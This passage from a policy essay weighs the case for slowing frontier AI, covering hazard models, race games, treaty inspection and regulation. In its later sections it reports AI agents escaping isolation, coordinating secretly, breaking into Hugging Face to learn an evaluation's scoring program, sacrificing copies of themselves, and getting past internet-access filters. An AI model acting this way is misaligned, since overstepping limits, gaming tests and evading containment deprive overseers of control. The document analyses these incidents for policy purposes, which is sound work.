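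A steady slowdown has no such advantage. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of computing power used for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old, a longer version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, raises it by 17 points, because most of the added time comes near the end, when the state hazard is highest.

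### The people who die waiting

Delaying AI leads to deaths if AI would have prevented them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, all of whom will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

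A simple example shows how he can reach that conclusion. Someone with 40 years left to live might live for 400 more if superintelligence goes well. If she cares only about how many years she can expect to live, she should accept up to a 90% chance that it kills her immediately. Jones's growth model gave a similar but weaker result when AI lengthened people's lives.

But her choice is between this gamble and never having superintelligence, which is a different decision from when to build it. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would reduce what living people could expect to gain by only about 0.75%. In the worked example, where the chance of survival without a delay is 68%, the delay would break even for them if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. Halving the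 step hazard lowers it by six points. A productive delay is therefore easily worthwhile even if only people now alive count. If nobody learns anything during the delay, more people die and the risk rises.

For many of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This strategy makes sense if researchers learn most from the finished system and can keep it contained while they study it. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that containment is hard to rely on.

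Critics have attacked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly for how people may use it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper expects people to cite its surgery comparison in favour of acceleration, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. A reply said that counting only people now alive may be one part of a more plausible view and need not be the right view overall. Bostrom had also planned to work out the timing that minimises existential risk, but he explains in his online introduction to the paper that he left this for later. People who give weight to future generations will accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk, because those generations would lose little if AI arrived a year late but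 would never exist if humanity died out.

### How much safety a month of research buys

Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and assumes that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure comes from another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that a system of outside risk assessments and legal limits would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to give the same result.

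Research could reduce the hazard much more slowly than Gan's rate and still justify a delay. In the worked example, researchers had to cut the step hazard by 20% in a year, or about 1.8% a month, which is roughly a fifth of Gan's rate. Keeping the hazard below Gan's ceiling without missing the deadline requires at least 57% of Gan's rate. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that a delay would lower the risk, but couldn't promise that the risk would be low.

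Some evidence suggests that safety research is speeding up. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, AI models far outperformed human researchers, but this doesn't show how much the models' solution would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed estimated how much precautions would lower that chance, but the precautions they had in mind might include very little research.

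Researchers could get closer to a measurement by planting hidden faults in a model and recording how many a separate team finds, then repeating the test a year later with newer methods. They would also need to try the same methods on a stronger model, because Gan's results depend heavily on whether knowledge carries over. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the period, Gan's plan does not work even at the assumed productivity. Someone would still have to judge what finding more planted faults implies about the chance of losing control.

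Better safety research may also change which systems developers release. In Binder's model, selfish developers accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity, even if they value their own survival, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company would release a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but not one with a 20% chance. If research lowers the risk of its latest system from 20% to 10%, the company will release a system it would otherwise have held back.

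## Whether a slowdown can be made to hold

Gan's plans lower the risk only if every leading developer follows them. A country or company that expects its rivals to cheat has a strong incentive to cheat first, and the usual argument against a slowdown is that nobody can remove that incentive.

### Why rivals race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on AI safety "seems fanciful to me". Many people share his doubt because they think each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

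*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this belief with a simple game. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and both states lose *C* if either loses control of the system. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none.

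Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that the loser of the race gets nothing, and that losing control is exactly as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1). With one of the paper's settings for how much haste helps, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. The model's formula then gives these payoffs, with state A's first:

| *C* = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
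| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

The result changes if both governments think losing control would be four times as bad as winning would be good:

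| *C* = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

Neither state now gains by breaking a mutual pause, since racing alone yields only 0.20. But a mutual race is also stable, because a state that pauses while its rival races does worse than one that races. With these settings, a mutual pause becomes stable once *C* reaches about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the winner's benefit, those thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

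A large lead creates a different problem. If the leader would win 88% of races run on equal terms and *C* is 2, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing roughly triples the laggard's small chance of winning.

The model's main weakness is its definition of a pause. When both states pause, one still wins, safely, so this "pause" is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium. If a state that pauses instead builds nothing, a lone racer always wins, and neither state gains anything when both pause. A mutual pause is then stable only when *C* is above about 5.7. Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival however large *C* is, because the rival's system endangers both states anyway. On these assumptions, fear of losing control can make a moratorium attractive, but each government would still need to know that the other was keeping to it.

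The outcome of the game depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimate of that harm is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters and polls. Voters' worries are only indirect evidence of how a government would act in a race, and President Trump's resistance to restrictions is evidence against such a rise.

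### Companies in the same race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. They model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that when the same resources are spread over more firms, more go to speed and AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Mergers and binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

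Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that the three competing laboratories in the previous section's scenario would take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%.

In Gan's model, the laboratories go too fast because each counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe and wants the commercial prize for finishing early. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap between a 75% risk and a 4% risk. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest is that strong. No strength of contest reproduces that speed if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, and the median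 AI researcher in the latest survey put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10%.

If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partway. September's White House accord doesn't change the pace in the model, because audits don't reduce what each company gains from going faster.

### What companies have done

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the models, a company that can't bind its rivals to a pause should behave this way.

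Later that year, OpenAI announced two pauses. In August it said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported. In September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

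Anthropic's November delay was different because no accident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It also built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic held back the general release of some advanced models and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

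Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks uses up half of a three-month lead. But none of these pauses stopped the industry. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, about six weeks after OpenAI's September announcement. When Anthropic announced its own delay, OpenAI proposed only future limits.

These cases show that a rich company can withstand a delay of some weeks, but not that it could withstand a year's delay. Its managers also decide for themselves when to resume. Employees of AI companies made a similar point in their July letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down together.

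### What inspectors could see

The most detailed plan for such tools is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI.

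The treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored data centre.

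Inspectors could check some activities much more easily than others. The table draws on the draft treaty and on *The Closing Window* (2026), a later work by Barnett, who co-wrote the draft.

| What inspectors check | Method | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Track the output of a few factories | Chip-making spreads to more countries |
| Existing chips | Sales records, electricity use, inspections | Smuggling, secret military sites |
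| Large training runs | Monitoring devices and inspectors in data centres | Splitting a run among many small sites |
| Research on algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Secret programmes, AI that does the research |
| Deletion of a dangerous model | None known | Hidden copies |

Better algorithms are the hardest problem because they also weaken the other checks. Sixteen chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After one year, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in eight months, and after three years in less than a month. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, at which rate the training would take 12 days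 after one year.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to track. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if governments limited only computing power, they would have to monitor ever smaller machines, and eventually home computers.

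Waiting makes a slowdown harder to enforce. Chips spread to more places, researchers publish methods for training models across many small sites, and companies build models that may themselves be dangerous. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fit in about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of such a model has been deleted. Barnett rates the creation of a dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible.

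Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. The argument is reasonable for modest steps, such as requiring chips to report their location, but it could justify a halt at any date. Action may also already be late by Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous system, which includes one that can substantially help build a more dangerous successor. AI models already do much of that work at some companies, so inspectors might have to monitor how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones.

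### How long an agreement could last

Deterring a cheat takes less inspection than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability *q* of being caught, cheating pays

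3.2 − 2.2*q*

which is less than 2.5 when *q* is above about 32%. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so the agreement relies on governments calculating correctly.

Inspectors have to find a secret programme before it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress from copying the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster.

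| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Racing yields 1.0, so the agreement stops being worth the cost of inspection shortly before month 19. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. If restarting after an alarm took two months, the agreement would end at month 11. It would last until month 25.5 if both countries committed to equal amounts of safety research and inspectors checked that too.

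Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so these dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The shrinking time to respond is harder to dismiss, because any growth in the chips available to a cheater would cause it. The draft treaty tracks new chips but lets companies keep making them. A treaty that also limited production would make the response time shrink more slowly, but it would cost industry much more.

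Greater danger doesn't always make cooperation easier. Gan also uses the scenario's own risk figures, which give a race an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, a country that caught its rival cheating would prefer to stay paused, because joining the race would probably kill everyone. Its rival therefore wouldn't believe a threat to restart, and inspections wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but by month 10 the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

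### An advantage for China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition.

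The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could safely pause. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while Amodei estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause agreed between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before a third country caught up.

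In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause, which lowers it to 27%. The follower loses its source of ideas, so it doesn't overtake the leader. But these figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79% rather than 7%.

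The timing of a slowdown also matters. In the scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk makes the American frontier safer but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97% if China keeps racing. Requiring researchers to use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. This is a serious problem for proposals to apply such rules only to American companies.

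The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for AI to stay under human control, but also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. Barnett wants to use export controls to keep chip-making in a few places, because that makes chips easier to track. China could hardly accept these controls as a neutral safety measure, because they also preserve an American advantage. Chinese companies showed little sign of slowing down in September, when ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* described the developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank".

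After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, the Express Tribune reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The draft treaty would also begin with transparency and confidence-building, but it would eventually put foreign inspectors in both countries' data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their mutual distrust, but counting missiles did not require inspectors to check what programs were running on a rival's computers.

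### When the pause ends

Capability could jump after a pause. In Gan's scenario, each laboratory has 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. If it then returns to full speed, the transition takes less than four months instead of 18.

The jump is not necessarily a disaster. If the first finisher ends the danger, a three-year joint pause with continued safety research lowers the worldwide risk to 2.3%, because researchers learn so much during it. But the scenario leaves out any danger from haste itself, and people would have very little time to notice and correct a mistake. Governments could reduce the danger by restarting slowly, but they would then have to limit speed after the pause as well as during it.

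They would also need rules for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares earlier treaties, including one that ran for 15 years and let a country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months is short compared with the years it takes to build missiles, but in Gan's scenario, the whole transition to AI that outperforms top experts takes less than six months after a three-year pause.

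### Whether enforcement needs mass surveillance

At a conference in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He had once preferred narrower technical rules, but said companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

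Nick Bostrom stated this worry in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a discovery that let almost anyone make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use it, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the destruction. To survive such a discovery, a society might need to watch nearly everyone closely enough to stop an attack in time, and governments might need the power to do this worldwide. Bostrom recognised that this power could produce a permanent tyranny.

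AI does not yet resemble Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, which people could make at home. If training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialised chips, governments can inspect data centres without monitoring private homes, as they already do with nuclear plants. Hodak's objection is therefore too strong when applied to a short pause that begins now.

This argument is much stronger against an indefinite slowdown. If algorithms keep improving, a small group may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on hardware that anyone can buy. Scher and colleagues hope their treaty would prevent this by restricting research, but that would put tens of thousands of researchers under observation and might still not stop a secret programme. They acknowledge that the treaty creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but reply that without it, one to ten people might control superintelligence.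 This supports the treaty only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence and succeed in controlling it, which they consider unlikely.

### The benefits that people would lose

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty has other drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors.

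Both they and Hendrycks would allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to existing models. Hendrycks adds that the leading laboratories apart from Google employ few people on healthcare, because they earn their money from coding. These points weaken the claim that a pause would immediately stop the search for cures, but they don't answer the concern that a much more capable general model might find treatments that narrow models and human researchers would miss.

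The length of the halt matters most here. At today's death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year halt, or 15% of the number now alive. Suppose AI would otherwise have saved all of them, and only people now alive are counted, as in Bostrom's surgery comparison. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% should then reject the halt even if it removed the risk completely, because it would lose 15% of living people to save an expected 10%. A five-year halt would lose less than 4%, and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to about 6%.

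AI might not prevent every death, and a smaller medical benefit would justify a longer halt, as would giving weight to future generations. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments to accept a halt that might last decades. For people who care mainly about those now alive, whether that risk is enough depends on how much AI would improve the health of those people.

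## Governing the technology without slowing it

Rules that don't slow development would avoid most of the losses a long halt would cause. Their supporters argue that the danger of a technology depends largely on how people build and use it. American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than three quarters since 1966, and governments achieved this with seat belts, crash tests and drink-driving laws, without slowing the development of cars. Amodei argues similarly that whether people lose control of an AI model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also wants limits on the pace of development, but others think that rules against particular harms, together with stronger defences, would be enough.

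### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that it will transform the economy over decades. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

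Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because, before a new method affects many people, companies must turn it into products, users must learn what the products are good for, and organisations must change their procedures and sometimes the law. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT introduced models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene and can worry less about the speed of development.

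For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, while non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Non-proliferation has worked moderately well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent, and that computing power is only the closest substitute. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that rivals can match the best models within months, and that a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat non-proliferation entirely. A society that had relied on non-proliferation would then have few other defences.

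Their main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, repairing software faster and testing it automatically. For years, some of the testing tools have been far better than any person at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download them, but they have helped defenders more than attackers. Governments didn't restrict computers, although the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. It eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

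Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that adoption is slow supports their forecast about jobs much better than their view of catastrophe. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Defenders often do have to wait, so slow adoption makes resilience harder to achieve. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, but a hospital may need years to replace the software the model can break into.

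Resilience is also no use once a harm is permanent. Better defences can still lower existential risk by stopping a smaller disaster from growing, as protective equipment might stop an outbreak, but they help much less if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

### How the premise fared in 2026

Most businesses are still adopting AI slowly, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, even though OpenAI has released manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open mathematical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this slow adoption. But AI companies are an important exception, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is trained. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing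 AI research.

On the other side, an August 2026 essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But two cases are very few, and a company can speed up its research considerably without automating all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results make the prediction look doubtful, but they don't refute it, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests.

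Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote to a September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs. This concession is important because people who want to slow AI mostly worry about that discontinuity. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it resembles earlier technologies, because an unprecedented technology could also have gradual effects at first. Yet it suggests that the framework's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, which is that slowing the defenders is especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

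### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should choose which technologies to speed up, favouring those that make defence easier over those that make attack easier. His examples include air filters that remove viruses, early detection of outbreaks, and software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws. This is a form of differential development, but Buterin adds the political argument that where defence is easy, as in the Swiss mountains, people can protect themselves without giving a central authority great power. Cleaning indoor air, for example, stops a pathogen whether it came from a laboratory, a terrorist or an animal, and doesn't require anyone to monitor biologists.

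The argument for governing the technology without slowing it is strongest for pandemics, where the defences are known and do not depend on forecasts about AI. It is weaker for software, because a model that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. It is weakest against a system that is better than people at planning, because nobody knows what to defend.

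Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, seems to recognise this. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed making the users and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to slow AI drastically by cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

Defence also needs money and organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend preparing now despite their doubts about how much automated research will speed AI up. But a government that neglects pandemic preparation for the reasons Leigh and Wiener describe will probably still neglect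 it when it is called AI resilience.

### What each instrument can and can't do

Testing a model before release lets its developer or an outside laboratory look for dangerous abilities while the model can still be withheld. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker. Testers will find behaviour that common, but if a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 test runs have a 90% chance of missing it. A model that performs a million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day. Tests before release also can't prevent harm from a model that a company uses only internally.

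An independent audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan and whether the evidence supports its claims. Auditors can report only on what they see, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its November review. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when companies choose and pay them. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Ramos asks in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* how anyone would select the evaluators inside AI companies, and the Gujarat study is useful evidence on that question. But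 a factory's pollution is much easier to measure than whether people could lose control of a model.

Incident reporting lets companies learn from one another's mistakes, as it does in aviation. It can't prevent the first accident, and a company can report only what it has noticed. The number of reports may also overwhelm reviewers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for.

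Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they can pay for, and compulsory insurance gives insurers a reason to inspect those companies and charge the careless ones more. American nuclear operators must insure each site for $500 million and share the cost of a larger accident up to about $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI would deter break-ins and fraud, but for the reasons Weil gives, it would do little to prevent a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the whole fund.

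Security standards protect a model's weights from thieves and keep agents inside the systems where developers test them. Even careful companies fail at this. Freedom Bunker reports that members of an online chat group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on its first day. Perfect security would still not stop a rival from training an equally capable model, and it could not recall a model that its developer had published for anyone to download.

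Biosecurity screening can stop someone who has dangerous instructions from an AI model but still needs the material. Companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* recommends using the limited time that controls on AI can provide to protect such materials, because they may stay scarce after dangerous models have become common. People can avoid screening by using a supplier that doesn't do it or by owning a DNA-making machine. AI can also disguise a dangerous sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins, and many of the new versions got past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

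These instruments would work better together, since a person trying to release a pathogen might have to get past a model's safeguards, a DNA supplier and a system for detecting outbreaks. If each independently stopped 90% of attempts, one in a thousand would succeed. They would do little about an AI system that was already out of control and could cause harm without a pathogen. Society depends mostly on testing, auditing and security at a few companies to guard against that danger, and a single failure could defeat all of these measures.

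### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. These powers give the Commission leverage over American companies, but it can't stop them from training a model or using it in the United States.

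California, Illinois and New York have passed laws of their own. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that raised $81.3 billion in November. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither California's law nor New York's gives regulators a general power to block a dangerous model.

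The only federal measure is the White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. The bills before Congress would go much further, but none has passed. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan distrusts self-regulation because Meta's earlier attempts seemed designed to forestall government scrutiny. She also argues that AI companies are already subject to laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices.

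### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack tested many of these safeguards at once. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. METR later investigated and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that some agents sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

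Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to the evaluation on 20 July, nine days after it had begun. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Two leading companies had therefore failed to contain their models, and outsiders learned of the Anthropic incidents months after they began.

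A test before release would not have prevented the attack, which happened during a test. The European Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that have not reached the market, so the Act may not cover an evaluation of an unreleased model. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in California's law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody was hurt in the attack. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether this incident qualifies. OpenAI also had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this "the big issue" and said other companies had the same gap.

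Existing law could still apply. Khan wants state and federal officials to hold AI executives accountable for the break-in. A negligence claim seems plausible, since the damage was limited and OpenAI could pay for it. A criminal hacking case would be harder, because such laws usually require someone to have intended the intrusion.

The attack is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the harm came from development, the stage they say matters less. They could fairly reply that it was an ordinary failure of computer security, that Hugging Face recovered, and that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented it. Isolation and monitoring are safety standards, and neither requires slower progress in itself. But OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its controls, and in September another of its agents got past a filter on internet access. If containment takes longer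 to improve than models do, a company that insists on good containment will have to slow down.

Companies and politicians changed more than the law did. By September, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters. Anthropic had by then promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. At the end of the year, no federal law required a company to report an attack like this one as an AI safety incident.

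### Too early, then too late

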